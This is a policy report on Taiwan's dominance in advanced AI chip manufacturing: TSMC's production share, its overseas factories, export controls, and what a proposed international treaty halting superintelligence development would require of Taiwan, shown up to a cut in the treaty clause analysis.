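# Taiwan's leverage and vulnerability as the main maker of advanced AI chips

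## Advanced AI chips, Taiwan's position and the idea of halt-conditioned supply

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-eastern coast of China. Its factories make almost all of the world's most advanced AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, and one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of them. This concentration interests researchers who want a treaty between governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task). Some of their proposals would let only states that accept the halt buy the chips. Such a scheme would need the cooperation of whoever controls Taiwan's factories. It would also require Taiwan to turn customers away while China claims the island as its own territory and refuses to rule out force.

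### From a design to a server

Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of the world's AI accelerators but owns no chip factory. The *Business* chapter of its annual filing to American regulators uses the industry term for this, "fabless". Nvidia's engineers produce design files that specify the position of many billions of transistors, and other companies manufacture the chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names most of these manufacturers.

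The files go first to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, and builds the circuits on it in layers, printing each pattern with light and then etching or depositing material. The finished wafer is sawn into dies, small rectangles that each hold one circuit. Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometres (7nm, 5nm, 3nm). The names stopped matching any real measurement long ago, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area and uses less electricity for each operation.

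A processor die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Nvidia's three HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. The processor and memory are then joined with very dense wiring in a step called advanced packaging, for which Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS method. Packaging used to be the low-cost part of chipmaking, but for AI accelerators it is as hard to replace as fabrication, and a processor die can't be used in a data centre without it.

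In the last step, manufacturers test the parts and assemble them into servers. For this work, Nvidia lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors, with liquid cooling. Nvidia says this supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

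TSMC has suppliers of its own, and some of them are as hard to replace as TSMC is. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists the bottlenecks as wafers, chip-design software, advanced optics and extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. He compares the chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. The comparison supports the idea that a handful of governments could police the trade. It also qualifies Taiwan's power. Taiwan can refuse to supply chips, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States can similarly withhold what Taiwan needs to make them, and no country can keep production going alone.

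### How TSMC came to lead

TSMC began as a project of the Taiwanese state. In 1976 the government persuaded the American electronics company RCA to transfer its chipmaking technology, and a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, sent engineers to RCA for training and then ran a demonstration factory. In the 1980s the government recruited Morris Chang to lead the institute and asked him to build a chip industry. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in TSMC, but the Dutch company Philips contributed $58 million, technology and patents for a little over a quarter of the shares. The state supplied 48.3% of the starting capital and pressed some of the island's richest families into supplying much of the rest. TSMC opened in 1987.

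Chang's idea was for the company to make only other firms' designs. Most chip companies then designed and manufactured their own products, so a designer without a factory had to rent capacity from a possible competitor and show that competitor its plans. TSMC had no products of its own, so designers could trust it with their files, and a company such as Nvidia (founded in 1993) could exist without paying for a factory. Orders from many customers kept TSMC's plants full and paid for the next node, which attracted the customers who most needed the newest process. Apple was the most important of them by 2014. TSMC was the first foundry to offer 7nm and then 5nm production, and the first company to use extreme-ultraviolet printing in high volume. Its revenue rose from $45.5 billion in 2020 to about $122 billion in 2025. The Taiwanese government is still the largest single shareholder, though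 foreign investors own most of the company.

### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan's official name is the Republic of China. Its government withdrew to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war to the Communists, who founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. The People's Republic claims Taiwan as a province but has never governed it. Taiwan runs its own affairs. It has an elected president and legislature, armed forces, a currency and, most relevant here, its own customs service and trade laws.

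Taiwan's standing abroad is much weaker than that list suggests. Only about a dozen states, most of them small, recognise it. It has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing. The United States moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. It still sells Taiwan weapons, but no treaty obliges it to fight for Taiwan. Because Taiwan's safety depends on American support that is not guaranteed, American requests carry more weight there than their legal force alone would give them.

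The same status complicates any treaty on AI, because Taiwan cannot simply sign it and sit beside a Chinese delegation. United Nations nuclear inspectors already work in Taiwan under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying that arrangement for chips.

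### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government permit before sending certain goods to certain buyers. Officials define the goods, usually by what they can do. The American rules for AI chips are based on processing performance, performance relative to the chip's size, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. Officials also define the buyers, by country or by a list of named organisations. A licensing office then decides on each application and may attach conditions.

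Nvidia's experience shows how finely officials can adjust such a system. In August 2022 the American government told the company that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China and Russia. In October 2023 the government extended the requirement to other chips above set performance levels, and to buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent company is Chinese. In April 2025 it added the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed. In August the government licensed sales to some Chinese customers, which brought in about $60 million. In February 2026 it licensed sales of small amounts of a better chip, the H200, on condition that every unit first pass through the United States for inspection, where it incurs a 25% tariff. When Nvidia filed its report that month, it had earned nothing under this licence and did not know whether China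 would let the chips in. The Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's data-centre products. Any plan that uses chips as a reward can influence a government only if that government wants them.

American law applies directly to Nvidia because it is an American company. To control a sale by a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer, the United States uses the foreign direct product rule, a family of rules that brings goods made abroad under American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, sets out two conditions in its *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. Second, it must be going to particular countries or to organisations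 on the Bureau's Entity List. Goods that meet both conditions need an American licence, regardless of who makes them or where.

Suppose that a Chinese company on the list designs a chip and orders it from TSMC. Even if no American firm is a party to the contract and the chip never enters the United States, it meets the first condition because TSMC's production lines contain American machines and engineers will have used American software. The order meets the second condition because the buyer is on the list. TSMC must then apply to Washington for permission to sell the chip. Every advanced foundry relies on American equipment, so the rule covers practically all leading-edge chip production. The Bureau first issued the Entity List version in May 2020, targeting the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and widened it that August. TSMC had already confirmed in July that it would stop shipping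 to Huawei by 14 September.

The first of the four questions for exporters in *General Prohibition No. 3*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2020 guidance, concerns the seller's "knowledge" about the item. A buyer can defeat that test by hiding behind another company. The Bureau has tightened the rules several times since. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added to the family of direct product rules, and in January 2025 it set out procedures for the checks that foundries and packaging companies should make on their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to the Bureau, a part that falls under the Entity List rule, such as a chip inside a larger machine, does not automatically bring the whole product under American law, and the exporter has to assess the product separately.

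### Supply on condition of a halt

Halt-conditioned supply means selling advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, only to states that have joined an international agreement to stop AI development towards superintelligence and that let others verify their compliance. Nobody has tried it. The clearest description of the mechanism is Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", which would support regulation of frontier AI rather than a halt. An international agency would certify each state's oversight of AI, and states could import large quantities of the best chips only once certified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states without international safeguards. A halt regime would use the same mechanism but require states to stop development towards superintelligence.

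Chips suit this purpose better than most goods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory. Taiwan would therefore also be the most natural place to begin an inventory of the world's AI hardware. The controls could also be narrow. Belfield et al. (2024) estimated that the best AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and under 1% of those on the more advanced nodes. That share has probably grown as more data centres have been built, and AI chips are worth far more than most chips, so the cost to Taiwan would be much larger than the fraction implies.

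Belfield argues that withholding chips is powerful partly because chips improve so quickly. They go out of date within a few years, so a state that loses access soon falls behind. This argument works for a race but is considerably weaker for a halt. If everyone else has stopped, a state with a warehouse of old accelerators doesn't fall behind, and it can still use them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, including old ones, and would have governments find and register the existing stock as well. Cutting off new supply limits how far a holdout can expand, but leaves it with the chips it already has.

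What a halt would require of Taiwan depends heavily on whether China takes part. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, with export controls on states that stay outside it. Taiwan would then be refusing chips to third countries with Beijing's approval. A coalition-first halt would instead start with a group of willing states that later press others to join. If China were among those others, Taiwan would be withholding chips from the one government that threatens to invade it.

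Three decision-makers share control over the supply that such sentences attribute to "Taiwan": TSMC, the government in Taipei and the government in Washington. TSMC chooses which orders to accept and how to divide scarce capacity, but it does not choose who ends up with an Nvidia accelerator, because Nvidia sells it. TSMC deals directly with the final user only when that user designs its own chips, as Huawei did. Taipei can require a permit for goods that leave the island. It probably has less control over servers that Taiwanese firms assemble elsewhere, and it has tended to persuade rather than command chipmakers on production priorities. During the chip shortage of 2021, for example, Germany's economy minister wrote to ask his Taiwanese counterpart to help get the island's chipmakers to produce more for carmakers. Washington can block a sale that both TSMC and Taipei would allow, through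 its authority over Nvidia and through the foreign direct product rule. It can withhold a licence, but it cannot use the rule to make TSMC ship anything.

Whether halt-conditioned supply could work depends on whether Taiwan can withhold the chips, whether it would, and how China would respond. Taiwan's ability to withhold them depends on its share of production and how much production is moving abroad. If Washington leads the halt, American law could provide most of the enforcement, and Taiwan would mainly have to cooperate. If the United States stays outside, Taiwan would have to refuse Nvidia and other American customers, defying the country it relies on for its defence. China could be a member of the regime or its main target, and in either case it claims Taiwan and cannot yet replace the island's factories.

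## Production data: how much Taiwan controls and how much is moving abroad

News reports often say that Taiwan, or TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Rekordowa inwestycja w USA. "Wieloletni megatrend"*, gave TSMC that share in July 2026 without specifying a node. The number seems to come from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, which put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10nm at 92% in 2019 and South Korea's at 8%. In 2024 the same two organisations put Taiwan's share at 69% for 2022, although Taiwan had lost no factories in between. The drop probably reflects both new Samsung lines and a change in how capacity was counted. The 90% figure is too imprecise to show whether Taiwan could withhold AI chips. That depends on leading-edge logic, accelerator dies and packaging,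 which need to be assessed separately.

### Leading-edge logic

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes the most regular data, which measure foundries' revenue. TSMC took 69.9% of the world total in 2025 and Samsung 7.2%, according to a TrendForce table printed by the trade site Evertiq in *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

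These shares include old nodes for cars and appliances, and they count TSMC's foreign factories along with its Taiwanese ones. They leave out the processors that Intel makes for itself. Combining them with the breakdown of TSMC's revenue by node in Verdict's *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan* (2026) gives a minimum for TSMC's share at a given node. In that quarter TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion, and 2nm wafers brought in 3% of its wafer revenue, 3nm 30%, 5nm 33% and 7nm 11%. Samsung's whole foundry business had revenue of $3.26 billion. The minimum assumes that all of Samsung's revenue came from the node in question, which greatly overstates its revenue from that node.

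| Definition of "advanced" | TSMC's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC's minimum share of foundry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2nm only | $1.2 billion | 27% |
| 3nm and below | $13.3 billion | 80% |
| 5nm and below | $26.5 billion | 89% |
| 7nm and below, with all of SMIC's revenue added to the rivals' | $31.0 billion | 83% |

The table slightly overstates TSMC's revenue, because the percentages apply to wafers and TSMC also earns money from packaging. The true shares must still be well above these minimums in most rows, since Samsung sells plenty of older chips. The "over 90%" figure is almost certainly right for TSMC's share among foundries at 5nm and below. The data can't support that figure at 2nm, because TSMC had only just begun selling 2nm wafers and Samsung had been shipping 2nm products since late 2025. TSMC expected its 2nm output to rise steeply in the following quarter, so this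 gap in the evidence should close soon.

Samsung is still the only other foundry selling such chips to outside customers in quantity. Its share has fallen from 9.4% in 2024 despite the new process, but Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* reports that it has a $16.5 billion order from Tesla for a future AI chip. Intel began volume production on a comparable process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own laptop and server processors, and is not in TrendForce's top ten. If Intel's own chips counted, Taiwan's share at the leading edge would be a little lower than it appears from the revenue data.

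The Taiwanese government uses a lower figure than the press does. In February 2026, a Cabinet spokeswoman said the island would keep 80% of the world's advanced-process capacity, according to *台積日本廠直攻3奈米 經長：台灣產業不會「空洞化」* in the Taiwanese daily UDN. She didn't specify which process nodes the figure covers either.

### Accelerator dies and their packaging

Production of AI accelerators is more concentrated than that of leading-edge chips in general, because TSMC makes the processor dies for the data-centre chips of all the main designers outside China, including Nvidia, AMD and Google. Huawei's accelerators, which now rely on SMIC, are the main exception, and Samsung makes a few designs for smaller buyers. No company publishes die counts by factory, but a reasonable estimate is that TSMC supplies more than 90% of the AI computing power sold each year and fabricates the dies for all but a few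 per cent of its share in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona factory is its only one abroad that can make these dies. The factory's 4nm process suits Nvidia's Blackwell generation but not the 3nm designs that follow.

AI now accounts for much of TSMC's business. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 22% for smartphones, according to Investing News Network's *TSMC Boosts US Presence with US$100B Arizona Investment* (2026). A rule that stopped all accelerator sales would therefore hurt the company's largest business much more than a rule that only changed who could buy them.

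Taiwan controls packaging more tightly than any other step. CoWoS capacity remains one of the biggest constraints on accelerator output, as TechSpot noted in *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026), and nearly all of it is in Taiwan. TSMC is adding a third and fourth packaging plant at Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. It also plans two in Arizona, but neither is running yet. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby and expects to start production in 2028.

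Most AI accelerator wafers made in Arizona are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. While that lasts, Taiwan's government could in principle withhold chips that TSMC made in the United States. The US government could keep the wafers in the country, but it would have few places to package them. Intel has its own packaging method in the United States, and some chip designers could switch to it, but they would have to redesign and retest their packages. The Arizona and Amkor plants will weaken Taiwan's hold on packaging towards the end of the decade.

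### TSMC's factories abroad

TSMC's large new sites abroad are in Arizona, Kumamoto in southern Japan, and Dresden in eastern Germany. Only some of their production lines matter for AI. The table shows the capacities TSMC has planned. In 2022, TSMC planned to make a total of 600,000 wafers a year at its first two Arizona factories, and the table divides that figure evenly between them.

| Factory | Process | Status in late 2026 | Planned wafers a month |
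|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4nm | In production since late 2024 | about 25,000 |
| Arizona, second | 3nm | Equipment going in; production in the second half of 2027 | about 25,000 |
| Arizona, third | 2nm and its successor | Under construction; production before 2030 | not published |
| Arizona, fourth to tenth | 2nm and below | Early construction or planning; no timetable | not published |
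| Kumamoto, first | 12nm to 28nm | In production since late 2024 | 55,000 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3nm | Production from 2028 | 15,000 |
| Dresden | 12nm to 28nm | Under construction; production around the end of 2027 | 40,000 |

The Arizona dates come mainly from IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Dresden will serve European carmakers and industrial firms. Its chips could not go into a competitive accelerator, and neither could those from Kumamoto's first factory or from a ¥282 billion venture with Sony to make image sensors. Taiwan approved the Sony venture in December 2026, according to UDN's *經部放行4件重大對外投資案 總額逾23億美元*. TSMC first planned Kumamoto's second factory for 6nm and 7nm chips, then asked Taiwan's investment regulators to let it switch to 3nm at 15,000 wafers a month, as UDN reported in *投審會核准台積電300億美元投資案*.

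TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown much faster than its output there. The company announced a single $12 billion factory in 2020, and by 2024 the plan had grown to three factories and $65 billion. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants. Both increases came while Washington was pressing for production to move.

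President Trump has given higher totals for TSMC's US investment than the company has. In October 2026 he spoke of $500 billion, and Taiwan's economy ministry replied that the publicly announced total was $265 billion, according to SETN's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元 經部：以公司說明為宜*. In December TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced "another 100 billion" alongside Trump in Arizona, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then told the news agency AFP that the total was still $265 billion, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026), so Wei was repeating the pledge made in July.

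At the start of July 2026 Taiwan's regulators approved $20 billion for TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, bringing the total approved in six decisions to $44 billion, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). That is a sixth of the $265 billion pledged, and TSMC has said the pace of the rest will depend on demand. Hesse's *TSMC-Aktie* (2026) summarises a CNBC interview in which TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that building in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, but that the first Arizona factory already yields as high a proportion of working chips as the best Taiwanese ones. If he is right about yields, the constraints on Arizona are money and time, and a determined government could supply the money.

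TSMC might also add a site in Texas, but nothing is settled. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent teams to evaluate Texas and was talking to Elon Musk about Terafab, a chip factory that Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan in Grimes County. The companies have announced $16.8 billion for it, and all its phases could cost as much as $119 billion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that Wei insisted TSMC would have to run any factory it took part in. Musk, however, had said that his companies would operate Terafab and might sublet part of the site.

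Intel is already part of Terafab and is supposed to provide its 14A process. TSMC's process might replace Intel's, or TSMC might only package the chips. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Tom's Hardware) treats the reported ownership plans as speculation. Morningstar analysts estimated that matching Terafab's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, but they left Texas out of their model because there was no agreement (reported by Asianet Newsable). The estimates below also leave it out.

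### The N-2 rule

Taiwan has tried to keep its best technology at home with a rule of thumb that factories abroad must use older processes than the newest one TSMC runs in Taiwan (N). Under "N-1", a factory abroad must be at least one generation behind, and under "N-2", at least two.

Neither formula appears in the law that officials cite, the *Industrial Innovation Statute* (Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). Under Article 22, companies investing in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount "shall apply for approval from the central competent authority before making the investment". The ministry sets the lists of countries, technologies and amounts by regulation. It may refuse approval or attach conditions on four grounds: harm to national security, harm to the economy, conflict with Taiwan's international agreements, and unresolved labour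 disputes. The article has no fixed exemptions because approval is discretionary.

The amendment passed in spring 2025 and left the start date of Article 22 to the Cabinet. Tom's Hardware, in *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, expected it to take effect by the end of that year. The ministry could already veto large projects, since the older version required approval for overseas investments above NT$1.5 billion, about $46 million (Taipei Times, 2025).

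The interpretation of the rule in terms of generations comes from ministers. Liu Chin-ching, then head of the National Development Council, told legislators in March 2025 that N-1 would apply to TSMC's American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). The premier confirmed during the final reading of the amendment that the government wanted an N-1 rule, heise online reported in *Now official*. Deputy science minister Lin Fa-cheng later described the stricter N-2 version to legislators. Taiwan News reported N-2 as the rule in force, but Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described it as a proposal.

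Lin's own example shows that the rule can be read in more than one way. If TSMC were making 1.2nm or 1.4nm chips in Taiwan, he said, only 1.6nm technology could go abroad. That is two steps back from 1.2nm but only one from 1.4nm. TSMC's plans make the steps harder to count, because from late 2026 it expects to have two flagship processes, an improved 2nm for phones and a 1.6nm process called A16 for AI and servers. A16 could count as a new generation or as a variant of 2nm.

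Arizona's second factory should start making 3nm chips in the second half of 2027, when Taiwan's newest process will probably be A16. If A16 counts as a new generation, 3nm will be two generations behind, as the rule requires. If A16 counts as a variant, 3nm will be only one generation behind and will break the rule until the next process, A14, arrives in 2028. The same problem applies to 2nm chips at the third factory.

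So far no public case shows the rule stopping a factory. When asked in February 2026 whether N-1 would apply to Kumamoto's move to 3nm, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said officials had originally written the standard to restrict investment in China. He added that in practice they also ask for it elsewhere, but that companies develop a process in Taiwan and use it for mass production there before moving it abroad anyway. When TSMC announced its extra $100 billion in July, the Cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)) and that it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States (Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*).

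TSMC has its own reason to follow the N-1 rule. It develops each new process in Taiwan because researchers and production lines need to work side by side, according to Arab48's *"تي إس إم سي" تدخل معركة الرقائق* (2026). This practice probably protects Taiwan's lead more than the rule does.

A less noticed part of Article 22, which matters more for a halt, lets the ministry act after an investment abroad has gone ahead. It may order "corrective measures" on the same four grounds and, in serious cases, order the company to withdraw. On paper this gives Taipei some power over a TSMC factory in Arizona, but it is very hard to imagine Taiwan using it against the United States.

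### Output outside Taiwan, now and around 2030

TSMC currently makes all its chips at 3nm and below in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel make the rest of the world's supply, and the revenue floor above implies that Samsung's share is at most about 20%. TSMC's Arizona plant makes 4nm chips, so it counts only under a wider definition, such as 5nm and below. TSMC earned about $26.5 billion from chips in that wider category in the second quarter of 2026, or $8.8 billion a month. At a rough price of $20,000 a wafer, that is about 440,000 wafers a month, of which Arizona's 25,000 would be about 6%.

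An estimate for 2030 needs more assumptions. The same method gives about 220,000 wafers a month at 3nm and below in mid-2026. This estimate assumes that TSMC raises that to 500,000 by 2030, partly by converting 5nm lines, as it has begun to do. In a slow case, Arizona's second and third factories each make 25,000 wafers a month and Kumamoto's second makes 15,000, for a total of 65,000 abroad, or 13% of the total. In a fast case, three more Arizona factories of the same size have also opened, which raises the amount made abroad to 140,000, or 28%.

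Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips outside Taiwan, so Taiwan's share of world output is lower than its share of TSMC's output. If TSMC has 90% of world output at these nodes in the slow case, Taiwan's share is 0.90 × 0.87, or 78%. If TSMC has only 80% in the fast case, Taiwan's share is 0.80 × 0.72, or 58%. Between about 22% and 42% of leading-edge output would therefore come from outside Taiwan, compared with perhaps 10% to 20% now.

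The wafer totals could easily be wrong by a third, but the range seems sensible given two other figures. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below would be in Arizona once it had completed the $165 billion plan. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected in 2024 that Taiwan would have 47% of capacity below 10nm in 2032 and the United States 28%. Trump promised that the United States would have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term in January 2029. That looks out of reach for leading-edge chips, because TSMC's second Arizona factory will have been running for little more than a year by then.

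If a halt started in the next year or two, Taiwan would therefore be almost as dominant as it is today. After 2030, Taiwan could still cause a severe shortage by refusing to supply chips, but a large buyer with American support could get a useful quantity elsewhere.

### Which suppliers could stop TSMC

Washington could act fastest because it can use a legal order, while other governments would have to wait for a shortage. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule requiring foundries to presume that logic chips at 16nm or below, above a certain number of transistors, are controlled AI chips unless an approved designer attests otherwise. The rule took effect on 19 November. By 22 November the press was reporting that TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments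 Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this. If the reports are accurate, an American rule changed what TSMC shipped within about a week, with no decision by Taipei.

The United States could also withhold chipmaking equipment and maintenance. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects each layer of a chip, and their engineers maintain it inside the factories. When Washington tightened its rules in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, within days. The company kept producing, but its expansion suffered. TSMC would probably also keep producing for weeks or months on spare parts, then lose output as its machines drifted out of tolerance. Its newest nodes would suffer first because they need the most careful adjustment.

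ASML's position is similar. TSMC already owns a large fleet of extreme-ultraviolet machines and has put off buying the newest model because of its cost. A Dutch ban on servicing these machines would be much more serious than a ban on new sales, which would limit TSMC's growth but not its current production. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan and had told this to officials worried about a Chinese invasion. If that is accurate, the Netherlands could in principle stop leading-edge production within hours.

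Japan's leverage comes mostly from materials. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist (the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern), about half of its silicon wafers, and nearly all of the machines that apply and develop the resist. Photoresist keeps only for months, so TSMC can't build a large reserve. In July 2019 Japan slowed export licences to South Korea for three chipmaking chemicals, including photoresist. Samsung and SK Hynix hurried to find stock and other sources, and their factories did not stop. A complete ban would be harsher, but a few months seems a fair guess for how long TSMC could keep producing from its stock. Huang, speaking of possible disruption from conflict in the Middle East, said that TSMC had widely spread suppliers and its own safety stocks.

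South Korea could cut shipments of finished accelerators within weeks by refusing to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even if TSMC kept making wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM, and accelerator makers hold little spare stock because demand is high. Micron could still supply HBM, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix also depends on TSMC for the logic die at the bottom of its newest memory stacks, while Samsung makes its own.

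If these governments opposed a halt, Taiwan could refuse to sell for only as long as it could bear having its own supplies cut.

### New chips and installed chips

How much a cut-off hurts a state that keeps its installed chips depends on how fast everyone else keeps building.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's main accelerator in 2023. It also found that this total had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

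Suppose a non-member holds 10% of this total, or 5 million, when its supply stops, and it can't smuggle chips or make its own. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so the chips it would have made for the non-member go to other customers, and the world total grows as before. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year, the non-member's share after *t* years is 10% divided by *g* to the power *t*.

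| Yearly growth of the world total | At the cut-off | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (recent trend) | 10% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 2-fold | 10% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.2-fold | 10% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| No growth | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The growth in the first row can hardly continue for three years, because it would bring the world total to about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents and there would not be enough power stations to run them. Even if the total only doubled each year, the non-member would lose three-quarters of its relative position in two years.

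A halt would probably move the world towards the lower rows, because its members would need fewer new chips. If they kept buying chips for permitted uses, some of the pressure would return, but somebody would then have to monitor their fast-growing stock.

The holdout's absolute capacity falls only as chips wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 3.6 million after three years. A tenth of the original stock, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40% of rated speed. This is about 80 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

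## Draft halt agreements: what they would ask of Taiwan and what it would cost

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 gives the most exact account of what a halt would require of Taiwan. They call its numbers guesses and expect negotiators to change many of them, but the draft is detailed enough to show what inspectors would do inside TSMC's factories and which decisions Taipei would give up.

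The draft agreement's central rule is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Members would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the inspections and answer to an Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China. The Council could act only when both countries agreed, and either could veto the agency's decisions.

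### Article VI, clause by clause

Article VI covers the production and sale of chips. The table lists what each clause would require of TSMC and of the Taiwanese government.

| Clause | Duty for TSMC | Duty for Taipei |
|---|---|---|
| The agency tracks new AI chips from fabrication until they reach a declared data centre | Open fabrication, testing and packaging lines to monitors, and account for every die | Give foreign inspectors a legal right of entry |
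| AI chip production stops wherever tracking is not possible or not yet in place | Shut AI lines until the agency accepts the monitoring | Order the shutdown and decide who pays for it |
| The agency oversees the closure or conversion of a monitored plant | Give notice before converting a line to another process | Let the agency supervise the work |
| AI chips: sales to members presumed approved, sales to others presumed denied | Ship only with authorisation | Refuse permits for non-members and police re-exports |
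| Chipmaking equipment: sales between members need the Council's consensus, sales to others presumed denied | Wait for approval before importing machines or sending them to Arizona or Japan | Accept an American and a Chinese veto |
| Other chips at 28nm or newer: sales to non-members need authorisation | Seek approval for phone, car and computer chips too | Extend permits to most chip exports |
| The Council may limit yearly output of AI chips | Work to a quota | Enforce the quota |

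Tracking would take the most labour. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so one wafer can yield more computing power than the draft allows outside monitored data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to follow individual wafers and account for the dies that fail testing. Past treaties are only a partial guide. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh trucks leaving former missile factories and sometimes X-ray them, but weighing a truck would not show what the chips inside can do. Scher and colleagues still think the work is manageable, because AI chips' large memory and specialised circuits make them easy to tell from phone chips, and because probably only two or three TSMC plants supported the process that most AI chips used in 2025. It would be sensible for inspectors to count most carefully at the packaging stage,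 because packaging happens at so few sites and a stolen die is of little use without memory attached.

Counting would also expose TSMC's yield, a secret that competitors would pay a great deal for. Anyone who knows how many wafers enter a line and how many good dies leave it can calculate the yield. Article X of the draft requires the agency to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Beijing is a major investor in SMIC, TSMC's Chinese competitor, so a treaty that Taiwan could accept would have to resolve this contradiction, perhaps by keeping yield data on TSMC's premises.

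The clause on untracked production could stop TSMC's AI chip production lines on the day the treaty took effect. Members would have 120 days to gather their existing clusters into declared sites, but Article VI gives factories no grace period. If monitors needed three months to set up, TSMC would lose three months of AI accelerator sales, or about $8 billion to $9 billion on the estimates below.

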